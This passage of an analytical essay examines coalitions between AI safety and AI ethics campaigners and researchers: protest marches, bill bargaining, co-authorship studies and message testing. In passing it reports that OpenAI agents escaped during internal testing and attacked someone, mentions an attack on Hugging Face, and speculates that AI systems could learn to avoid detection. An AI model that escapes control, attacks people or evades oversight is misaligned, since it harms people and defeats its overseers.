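1. Arguments about loss of control are too complicated to attract a large following. Organisers will therefore have to appeal to other worries, such as jobs, inequality and the environment.
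2. People who join a movement commit themselves to vague ideas and specific demands. If its leaders change the demands, members may feel betrayed and the movement may split.
3. Useful demands on AI keep changing, because the technology does. Leicht's examples are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules that apply above 10<sup>25</sup> calculations in training. He thought a movement built on either would already have been stuck with an unworkable policy.
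4. Members cannot see whether they are succeeding. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and explain why. Nobody can watch the risk of extinction fall.
5. The movement therefore drifts towards causes that are easier to understand, such as hostility to large companies. Politicians can satisfy it with laws that do little to prevent a catastrophe.

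Leicht also thought a movement would put existing support at risk. Politicians take public concern seriously when it seems spontaneous, as it seemed to be before the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. If donors had visibly organised that concern, opponents could have dismissed it as artificial. People who know little about AI safety would also judge its quiet policy experts by the most embarrassing protesters.

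The attack on Hugging Face has since weakened part of this argument by giving campaigners a visible example, and they could count similar incidents. But a year with no recorded incidents might mean only that AI systems had become better at avoiding detection, so the count would be less reliable than a count of road deaths.

Leicht's example of a successful movement, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, also raises a difficulty for him. The campaign united people with very different complaints because they all wanted one thing. He said AI safety had no comparably ambitious demand, but a global pause is at least as ambitious. PauseAI put that demand in its name, and *One year of PauseAI UK*, the British branch's account of its work, describes this as a safeguard against losing sight of its goals. A pause also depends less on technical details than a threshold does, though a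 treaty would still have to define what companies must stop doing.

Leicht anticipated this argument and replied that the anti-European crowd could not be redirected to another cause after the referendum. That is a problem for anyone who needs a permanent movement, but a coalition that wants to pass one law can accept that limit.

### Whether narrow groups add up

Leicht's alternative was separate organisations, each speaking for a particular group of people on a subject they know. He praised Encode, which speaks for young people and had made progress with legislation against sexual images of children. Other groups might represent workers or artists who want copyright protection. A narrow group is less likely to drift, because its members joined for its main purpose. If such a group embarrassed itself, the public would be less likely to blame AI safety researchers.

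Suppose that in the council of 100 members, 20 listen mainly to parents, 20 to trade unions and 15 to artists. A bill making AI companies pay for the harm they cause might appeal to all three groups and pass with 55 votes. A bill letting a regulator halt the training of a dangerous model would do nothing in particular for parents, workers or artists. These 55 members would therefore help prevent catastrophe only by voting for measures that also dealt with those groups' own complaints.

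Somebody would therefore still have to campaign directly against catastrophe. Leicht expected narrow groups to provide "cloud cover and political muscle" in one policy fight after another. But Encode's work on images of children shows that such a group can make progress on its own subject, not that legislators who restrict those images become more willing to regulate the training of advanced models.

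His own objection about artificial support also applies to his plan. If a foundation worried about extinction funded an artists' group, the industry could call the group a front. The group would have a good answer only if its members had chosen its demands and the foundation had been open about why it funded them.

### The London march

Two British groups tried to cooperate without a shared framing when they marched through London on 28 February 2026. PauseAI UK wants a global halt to developing more advanced AI until people know how to make it safe, while Pull the Plug campaigns mainly against existing harms. Harry Atkinson had started Pull the Plug only months earlier with Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. They wanted the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. Assemble,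 a group that promotes such assemblies, also took part.

Before the march, Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said that most people in AI safety favoured coalition protests in theory but had misgivings when they had to work with groups that did not emphasise existential risk. He was relying on conversations, and a colleague asked whether this majority existed, since many people feared a conflationary alliance. Another said binding assemblies would probably be a disaster because much of the public had been wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Somebody answered that assembly members are paid to study a subject in depth, which seemed to produce reasonable policies.

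Miller dealt with the misgivings by keeping the two groups' identities separate. PauseAI UK wrote its own demands, all about slowing advanced AI development, and collected its own sign-ups. PauseAI advertised an "AI Safety March" on its registration page, though the description below also called it the "March Against the Machines". In its press release, PauseAI (2026) asked the heads of AI companies to publicly support a pause. It described Pull the Plug as concerned with current products and democratic oversight, and quoted its spokesperson on politicians who let AI change people's lives without asking them.

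About 300 people attended the march at its peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. PauseAI UK reported that the two groups turned out in equal numbers, and a reader of its account calculated from this that about 150 people had come to ask for a pause. On those figures, the alliance doubled the size of the march, but PauseAI's own turnout had also grown severalfold. Some of the 150 may have come because they expected a larger event, so the alliance's effect is hard to measure exactly.

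The speakers had little in common except their opponents. Irina Tavera of PauseAI warned about autonomous weapons and compared AI with nuclear arms. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's offices, the host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies with its jobs, data and children, and the crowd shouted "no" each time.

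The march's organisers evidently reached people outside the usual AI safety circles. Many marchers brought up data centres and their water use. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that called AI a thief, and a musician suggested licences that would permit only worthwhile uses of AI. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, feared the outcome of Bostrom's thought experiment, in which an AI turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Transformer's reporter asked some marchers about a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that had dominated that week's news, but they had not been following it.

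Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the marchers that despite their different concerns they had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down". This overstated their agreement. Pull the Plug says it is not against AI, and a citizens' assembly might vote to build it faster. The groups shared a general direction and a dislike of the AI companies' power, but each had its own remedy. Stix and Maas would consider this too vague for a policy, but it was enough for a march, which only required people to take part.

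### After the march

The day ended in a church hall in Bloomsbury, where Assemble ran a model people's assembly. Dozens of participants worked out a strategy for building the movement, which Pull the Plug was to promote, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*. Since then the two groups seem to have done little together in public.

On 21 November 2026 hundreds of people marched from near the BBC's central London office to Downing Street. *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (News, 2026) named only PauseAI UK as the organiser. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quoted three marchers, who talked almost entirely about extinction and loss of control. Three people are a small sample, but water and copyright had been prominent concerns in February.

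Pull the Plug planned its own march for two weeks later, also starting at the BBC. In *Let People Control AI*, it invited anyone concerned about AI and listed misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and environmental damage, but didn't mention extinction or PauseAI. On the registration form, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, supporters could choose to walk with a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, while a PauseAI member would have had to tick "Other".

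The two groups need not have quarrelled, since they had never merged and neither had to break away. But they do disagree about tactics. Members of Pull the Plug interrupted a technology dinner in a London hotel to shout at a speaker from Nvidia, according to a news report that Formosa Deportiva republished as *Pull the plug*. Fournes called direct action like that of climate protesters, such as gluing themselves to roads, "extremely counterproductive", because companies could use it to portray the whole movement as criminal.

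Supporters of Pull the Plug and PauseAI differ less than the groups' slogans do. Emma, a bartender who filmed the interruption at the hotel, had joined Pull the Plug after the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's warning. Miller, handing out PauseAI leaflets in Brixton, met people worried about schoolchildren's minds and careless office work. Each group was attracting people with the other's concerns, which might make another joint march easier to organise than one would expect from the groups' websites.

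### When a bill has to change

Marching together is an easier test of cooperation than backing a bill, because legislators can amend the bill. An agreement that omits its members' reasons doesn't help them decide which amendments to accept. Stix and Maas warned of this brittleness. Their advice to keep agreements concrete prevents vagueness but doesn't solve this problem. If two groups have agreed to demand three safety tests and a minister offers one, they still have to decide whether one is enough.

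PauseAI UK has been looking for organisations to support an AI Liability Bill, which it considers the most useful law Britain could realistically pass soon. Suppose Pull the Plug joined, and the government offered to pass the bill if it covered only products on sale. The parents of a teenager harmed by a chatbot could still sue, but the bill would not cover a company whose agents escaped during internal testing and attacked somebody, as OpenAI's did. Pull the Plug might reasonably accept the offer, while PauseAI would lose the part it most wanted.

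Opponents can exploit this. In the council of 100 members, the joint bill on hiring software and catastrophes had 60 supporters, 30 from each group, and 40 opponents. The opponents could propose deleting everything about catastrophes. If the 30 members who care most about hiring software agreed, the amendment would pass by 70 votes to 30. The 30 who fear catastrophe might then abstain from the final vote, and the bill would fail by 30 votes to 40, leaving both groups with nothing. If the hiring group foresaw this and voted against the amendment, it would fail by 60 votes to 40 and the original bill would pass.

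Allies can protect themselves by telling each other beforehand which clauses they cannot give up, and promising to oppose any amendment that removes one. To do this, they need to understand each other's reasons but don't have to accept them. Researchers need similar candour for critical bridging, which means working together on shared problems while openly stating the remaining disagreements. The drawback of a firm promise is that the allies may have to reject a weaker bill that would have helped some people.

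Shared reasons would not remove the difficulty either. Two people who fear extinction could disagree about a bill that only required companies to report incidents. One might see it as a first step, and the other might think it would let politicians claim they had dealt with the problem. They would at least be judging the bill by the same standard, which makes their dispute easier to settle. Allies with different reasons have to bargain, and they need to trust each other about what they cannot give up.

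## Whether researchers fight or ignore each other

Most researchers in AI ethics and AI safety ignore the other group in their papers, and few attack it. Anyone who wants a common research field might therefore only need to introduce the two groups, rather than persuade people who have quarrelled to work together.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined who writes papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

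Roytburg and Miller wanted to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose four safety researchers and four ethics researchers write ten two-author papers. Four are by two safety researchers, four are by two ethics researchers, and two are by one of each. Eight of the ten papers are within a field, so homophily is 80 per cent. If everyone chose co-authors at random, it would be about 43 per cent, since each person has three possible co-authors in their own field and four in the other.

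In the real network, 83.1 per cent of partnerships were between researchers in the same field (homophily), compared with about half if they had chosen partners at random. The figures for each field were lower, at 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, because each partnership between the fields is included in both fields' totals.

Roytburg and Miller also concluded that very few people connect safety and ethics. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between researchers in the two fields, where each person in a chain has written a paper with the next. In their detailed results, the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of these chains. Their abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results give the figure for authors, not papers.

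### Is it a schism?

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism", which suggests something worse than ordinary specialisation. Their own checks give that word limited support.

Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the authors and repeated the count. The best-connected 5 per cent now lay on 86.4 per cent of the chains, almost as many as before. So the concentration arises mostly because a few people write many papers with many colleagues, which would be true whichever two groups one compared. They also describe the connections as fragile, because the share held by the top 1 per cent of authors fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected people. But the top 1 per cent is only about 46 people, so this probably removed all of them, and the share fell to zero with shuffled labels too.

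The distances between researchers are similarly ambiguous. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, against an expected 21.5 per cent if labels made no difference, so field does matter. But only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, which means an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. At seven steps, the gap between the fields was no longer statistically significant.

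The labels may also overstate how many people work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the proportion of its matching terms that came from the safety list, and scored authors by adding up their papers. Anyone with terms from both lists counted as mixed. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with a schism. But the safety list included words as ordinary as "testing" and "validation", so a fairness researcher who mentioned testing her method could have been counted as mixed without ever thinking about loss of control.

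It is unclear how Roytburg and Miller treated these mixed authors when they calculated homophily. The percentages for safety, for ethics and for the whole network match a network with only two groups, so they seem either to have left mixed authors out or to have assigned each one to safety or ethics. If they left them out, the 83.1 per cent describes fewer than half of the authors.

The study also lacks a comparison with other specialisms. Researchers tend to write with their supervisors, students and nearby colleagues, so speech recognition and computer vision researchers would probably show high homophily too, without any schism between them. Shuffling the labels shows that field affects the choice of co-authors, but not that it matters more here than elsewhere. Measuring several other pairs of specialisms in the same way would show whether it does.

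The two groups at least publish in many of the same places. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences, most of which Roytburg and Miller had also covered. General conferences on machine learning and language processing published 97.1 per cent of the safety papers and 65.8 per cent of the ethics papers. Ethics researchers had not withdrawn to conferences of their own, but safety research had grown faster, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when it overtook ethics.

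Silva and Oduro defined safety more narrowly than Roytburg and Miller, who included much research on making ordinary AI systems reliable and explaining the systems' decisions. Any count of people who cross between the fields depends partly on where the researcher draws the boundary.

### Four ways of treating the other side

Researchers who don't write papers together may still read each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) therefore looked at what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about each other's field. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers and from *AI Safety for Everyone*, their earlier review of published safety research. They could get the full text of 3,536 papers.

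A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The score for engagement measured how directly its authors discussed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. The score for integration measured how far they combined the two fields' concerns in a single framework. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated 3 and 4 as high, which produced four modes:

- In radical confrontation (high engagement, low integration), researchers try to discredit the other field.
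- In disengagement (low on both), they refuse to deal with the substance of the disagreement, for example by calling it a distraction from technical work.
- In compartmentalized coexistence (low engagement, high integration), they make room for the other field's topics but avoid the difficult questions. One team might take fairness and another alignment, without asking how their work interacts.
- In critical bridging (high on both), they state their disagreements openly but still cooperate, for example by designing tests of AI systems together.

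Nearly all the papers fell into one mode.

| Mode | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disengagement | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the total. The term sounds more hostile than the evidence supports, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but the model could apply it to any paper that was silent about the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers did not mention the other field at all. Someone who tests whether a car's software can read a dirty road sign has little reason to discuss the quarrel between ethics and safety. The count does not distinguish contempt for the other field from ignorance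 of it or a sensible division of labour.

Ethics researchers were more than four times as likely as safety researchers to confront the other side. Some of them made the distraction argument. Others pointed out that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works well, when many systems in use do not. The difference may reflect what the two fields publish as much as how their researchers feel about each other. Ethics conferences welcome essays on where AI is heading, whereas researchers reporting a typical safety experiment have little reason to criticise anyone. Confrontation is not always harmful, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think it can expose whose evidence people accept and whose they dismiss.

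### How far to trust the scores

To check the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves. These were the 172 that the model had at first placed in the three rarer modes and a random 100 from the disengaged group. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

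They then read the model's reasons wherever its scores differed from theirs, and changed their own scores when they thought the reasons were good. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62. Some of the changes no doubt corrected real mistakes, since people get tired and miss things in long papers. But the higher figures partly measure how persuasive the model was. A reader who accepts a fluent explanation of why a paper deserves a 3 might have accepted an equally fluent one for a 2. Comparing the model's scores with those of a third person who had not seen its reasons would have been a better test.

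The sample of disengaged papers was also small. If 2 per cent of the papers the model classed as disengaged were misclassified, that would be about 67 papers, more than it classed as critical bridging. A sample of 100 would contain only about two of them.

The main result could hold even with much larger errors. If the three rarer modes were really twice as common, more than 90 per cent of papers would still be disengaged. The difference between the fields is less certain because it depends on 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers. Changing a few scores would alter the ratio considerably.

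### Where the fields meet

Researchers who engage with the other field often write about how to align AI systems with human values. Nearly a third of the papers in each of two groups, critical bridging and radical confrontation, dealt with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of disengaged papers. Reward modelling, in which developers train a system to predict which answers people prefer, was also more common in those two groups.

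Suppose a company pays people in two countries to rate a chatbot's answers, and the raters disagree about jokes on religion. A researcher engaged in critical bridging might adapt the training method so that the chatbot takes account of both views. A more confrontational researcher might deny that anyone can combine such views into a single target, or has the right to. The two researchers disagree, but each has to understand what the other is doing, and most of their colleagues lack that understanding.

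Technical research on reliability rarely brings the fields together. A fifth of the disengaged papers proposed ways to make systems withstand errors or attacks, but none of the 59 critical-bridging papers or 32 radical-confrontation papers did.

This separation can do harm when a safeguard has side effects. Developers filter out hate speech and other toxic language, and Silva and Oduro point to several papers showing that such measures can harm speakers of African American English. Those papers describe a fault in a safety measure, but they were presented and published as ethics work. A safety engineer who reads only safety papers could build another filter with the same fault.

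Silva and Oduro argue that the narrow scope of safety research reflects whose suffering its researchers regard as catastrophic. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers they studied mentioned harm to people or social groups in the abstract, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers, and no safety paper named Black communities. They acknowledge that some of this follows from their definitions, because they classed most research on social bias as ethics. By their figures, the safety papers were rarely about catastrophe either. Only 28 of 2,182 concerned biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception by models or methods of controlling them. Most safety researchers were studying how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses or training them to behave.

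Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint studies of how safeguards interfere with one another and who suffers when they do. They see an even larger opportunity in research on whether tests of AI systems measure what they are supposed to. Ethics researchers complain that many standard tests come without a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may instead detect whether the sentence contains a word such as "not". Both groups have identified the same weakness, which researchers can study without taking a position on extinction risk.

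They also recommend work on what happens when many AI systems interact, a subject that only six of the papers in the rarer modes addressed. The attack on Hugging Face should make it easier to persuade people in both fields that the subject is urgent.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not want everyone to practise critical bridging all the time, because they think separate communities can preserve a useful variety of approaches and some disagreements about values should remain. Their evidence supports cooperation on particular problems, but they did not study whether the two communities could merge or whether their members could agree on a philosophy.

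### Outside the papers

Published papers do not record insults on social media, why a laboratory rejected a job applicant, or who avoided a conference because of the other attendees. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that funding and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation, and leave these to researchers who can do fieldwork.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety, ethics and neighbouring fields and interviewed 17 of them. They mainly wanted to learn why so few people in these fields do research with human participants, but the answers also help explain why the fields have so little contact.

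Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one area of research. Those with technical, social-science and policy backgrounds largely agreed about how serious four risks were, and rated both human extinction and biased decisions as high risks. But the technical researchers worked with people from other disciplines least often.

The interviewees described fairly mundane obstacles. One student's supervisor cared only about improving test scores and building artificial general intelligence, so the student planned to slip social questions into what would look like an ordinary AI thesis. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with human participants because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "woman" research. Money was another obstacle. One interviewee said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had needed $300,000 for an experiment on how people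 interact with AI and lost the grant. A safety researcher who wants to learn from social scientists might therefore be unable to afford their methods.

These accounts suggest that researchers often know little about the other field because of their training, supervisors and budgets. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, and researchers who despise the other side had little reason to attend. The interviewees had also volunteered to talk about research with human participants, so most were probably sympathetic to such research. The survey is therefore better evidence that some researchers want to cooperate than that hostility is rare.

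### A joint association

The conference belonged to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), named for both safety and ethics. The association grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, according to CDAC Network, an affiliate whose director sits on its council. The computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a registered non-profit that November.

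The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in Paris on 6 and 7 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit. ICT4Peace, which took part, reported that participants came from universities, companies, governments and campaign groups. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action, according to Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference, at UNESCO's headquarters in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

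The association has attracted people from both sides. Surf Wiki's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists both Bengio and Crawford on the steering committee. Bengio signed the extinction statement, and Crawford was one of the first to call fears of superintelligence a distraction. Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* records that speakers at the 2026 conference presented an index of AI and human rights and another of AI and democratic values.

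The two sides do not have equal weight there. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed said that "the safety groups have money and presence". Another thought the conference had offered only superficial opportunities for bridging, which "didn't quite work this year". In *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, whose pause letter Gebru and her co-authors disowned, announced a $1.95 million grant for the association's general support. The grant does not prove that the institute influences the programme, but an ethics researcher who already distrusts the institute may hesitate to join.

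The association published Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* in its own conference proceedings in July 2026. Roytburg and Miller welcomed the association but noted that, like other conferences, it tended to separate safety and ethics topics when it invited papers. Researchers can then attend the same two-day conference without hearing each other's talks, which would be compartmentalized coexistence. Roytburg and Miller propose sessions that accept only papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both fields. This rule would make researchers find partners in the other field, though some might add a name just to qualify. Cooperation would be harder to fake if both fields worked on a shared test. Roytburg and Miller suggest one that an AI model could pass only by resisting attempts to get round its safeguards and by treating different groups of people fairly.

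## What the public hears: distraction and persuasion

Two political scientists tested the distraction argument on ordinary people and found no sign that hearing AI could kill everyone made them less worried about biased software, fraud and lost jobs. But campaigners also need people to act, and messages about extinction have done badly in tests of what moves people to do so.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

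*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reported three online experiments with participants in the United States and Britain. The experiments had 10,800 participants in total, according to an announcement by Emma Hoes reprinted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about an AI catastrophe, harm that AI already does, or its benefits. The headlines would therefore have been the likely cause if one group had ended up less worried about discrimination than another.

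The headlines about catastrophic risks made participants more concerned about those risks but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than extinction did. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

The result makes sense if people do not have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. A father who reads that companies cannot control their models may also trust them less with his daughter's homework. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* makes this argument generally, but objects that Hoes called the catastrophic predictions "sci-fi doom" in her announcement. If she was biased against those predictions, the bias should have pushed her towards finding that they distract people from other dangers.

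However, the experiments tested only mild exposure. Reading a few headlines in a survey is not much like living through the weeks of coverage that followed Coxon's resignation, and an effect too small to detect after one sitting might build up over time. People who tell a pollster they are very worried about both dangers also have limited time for activism, and may have to choose which march to attend.

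### News, money and hearings

Editors, foundations and legislatures regularly have to make similar choices. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI a year, six of them on present harms. After a frightening resignation, it gives three of those six to loss of control. Voters may be as worried about discrimination as before, but the committee now holds half as many hearings on present harms.

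Now suppose the fright leads the committee to hold 20 hearings, eight of them on present harms. Those eight are two more than before, but their share has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent. Critics who complained about the share and defenders who pointed to the number would both have their facts right.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) supports the defenders, concluding that claims of distraction are largely unsupported because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and in some cases has grown alongside talk of extinction. This is evidence against the simplest version of the distraction argument. But millions of people began using chatbots in the same years, which would have drawn attention to their faults anyway. Attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

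Until 2025, the public may not have been interested enough in extinction for it to distract them from other issues. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. But search data reveal little about what ministers read or whom they meet.

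Some critics are concerned more with distraction in institutions than among the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The same paper treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. These can change without any change in public opinion. The British government did not need voters to stop caring about bias before it told its renamed institute not to work on the subject. That decision had more to do with security than with extinction, so it shows that institutions can drop a subject, but not that concern about extinction is the cause.

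The effect on funding is especially hard to trace. Civil rights groups lose money if a longtime donor switches to research on loss of control, but not if the new funding comes from a donor who would otherwise have paid for malaria research. A table of what foundations spend on each kind of AI risk would look much the same in either case. Asking donors what they gave up would be more informative, although they might not know.

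### Which messages move people

Trippenbach and his colleagues wanted to find the messages most likely to make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The poll used maximum difference scaling. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and people picked the most and least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each message appeared 3.3 times per person on average and about 3,500 times across the whole sample. A message scores zero if people pick it as most and least compelling equally often.

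Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall, and only fourth among people aged 18 to 24, who liked it more than most. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people do not seem to reject a message merely because it is about mass death.

Forcing people to choose between themes makes sense if a campaigner has room for only one message on a leaflet. But one theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people, and the survey did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. Jobs, the winning theme, may also be less useful than its ranking implies. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

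Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, and their co-authors work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They place themselves in the AI safety community and are not hostile to people who fear extinction. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved the community's members to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons those warnings do not work on most people. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to information they can relate to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion by depicting nuclear war. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many could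 remember bombed cities. If this explanation is right, a real example of AI escaping control should make the larger danger easier to believe.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026, in which 3,467 British adults read about various AI harms. On the Lab's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

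The scores are not percentages of people, and an index that gives 100 to the top harm and spreads the others out below it could make a modest difference look enormous. For example, if 28 per cent of those who read about the environment signed a petition and 24 per cent of those who read about extinction did, their scores could still be far apart. The two percentages would be more useful to a campaigner deciding what to print on a leaflet.

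The Lab recorded its plans before the trial, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. In Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it had also appealed for $52,750 to run experiments of this kind. The appeal listed the Lab's funders over the previous year, including the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, but it is unclear whether any of them paid for the trial.

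Warnings about AI's environmental harms may persuade people partly because people overestimate those harms. AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* reports that 41 per cent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's effect on the environment, compared with 29 per cent for meat production and 23 per cent for air travel. By most estimates, meat production and air travel each warm the planet more than AI does. A campaign that relies on this concern could lose supporters when they learn this, though residents who object to a data centre's noise or its effect on their electricity bills would still have reason to stay.

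### Weapons, companies and bias

The best message also depends on what campaigners want people to do. Other research by Social Change Lab, seen by Transformer, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. Yet in the March trial, environmental harms did most to make people willing to act. People may be frightened of autonomous weapons but not know what to do about them, whereas they can attend a planning meeting about a data centre.

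Fear of military AI may not lead people to oppose it either. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Weapons that kill without human control had the least support in every country. But contrary to the researchers' prediction, people who saw AI as risky were more likely to support military AI in general. These people may think their own army needs AI because it is so dangerous, but the survey shows only that the two opinions are correlated. Still, campaigners who frighten people about AI weapons should perhaps call for a treaty at the same time.

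Corporate power has had less direct testing. Inequality was the closest theme in the American survey, where it finished in the lower half, although people aged 25 to 34 liked it best. In Seismic's earlier research in five countries, 42 per cent of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33 per cent thought they did. Campaigners therefore have an audience for criticism of the companies, but these results are not evidence that such criticism makes people act.

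The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on experiments with 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants read a short message about AI and bias, while a control group read nothing. Based on its wider research, the institute advises campaigners to move away from stories about corporate interests and inevitable harms, and to explain how people can design AI to reduce bias. The experiments ended before most of the public had heard of the risk of extinction from AI, so they cannot show how bias and extinction compete for attention now.

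One of the institute's smaller studies, which tested definitions of AI on 250 people, raises a problem for a movement that wants to address every AI risk. Describing AI as a process for finding patterns in large amounts of data improved people's understanding, and the two most effective definitions also made them less inclined to think of AI as sentient or conscious. Fairness campaigners would welcome this. But people who picture a program sorting data may find it harder to imagine agents breaking into another company's computers, so campaigners who warn about such agents will have to explain that software can pursue a goal without being conscious.

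### A real example

Engagious, a research firm, was testing messages on AI risk when the details of the Hugging Face attack became public. It held focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who rated messages on a dial as they listened. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

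For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three men with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering. They brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

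Engagious, which did not name a client, recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, data centres and children, then describing Hugging Face, then introducing future catastrophes, and ending with specific laws. But it also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. The August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber. The firm did not report trying the steps in a different order, so a speaker who began with Hugging Face might do just as well.

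The groups also heard an optimistic script about AI and did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. This offers campaigners only limited reassurance, because the industry can pay for more persuasive scripts.

A longer explanation of catastrophic risk may also persuade people. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, 79 per cent of participants said they were more concerned after about three minutes of such material, and 80 per cent said they were more supportive of regulation. These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because participants may have said what they thought the researcher hoped to hear. Hoes and Gilardi's comparison of randomly chosen groups is better evidence that talk of catastrophe can raise concern about it.

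### Support and salience

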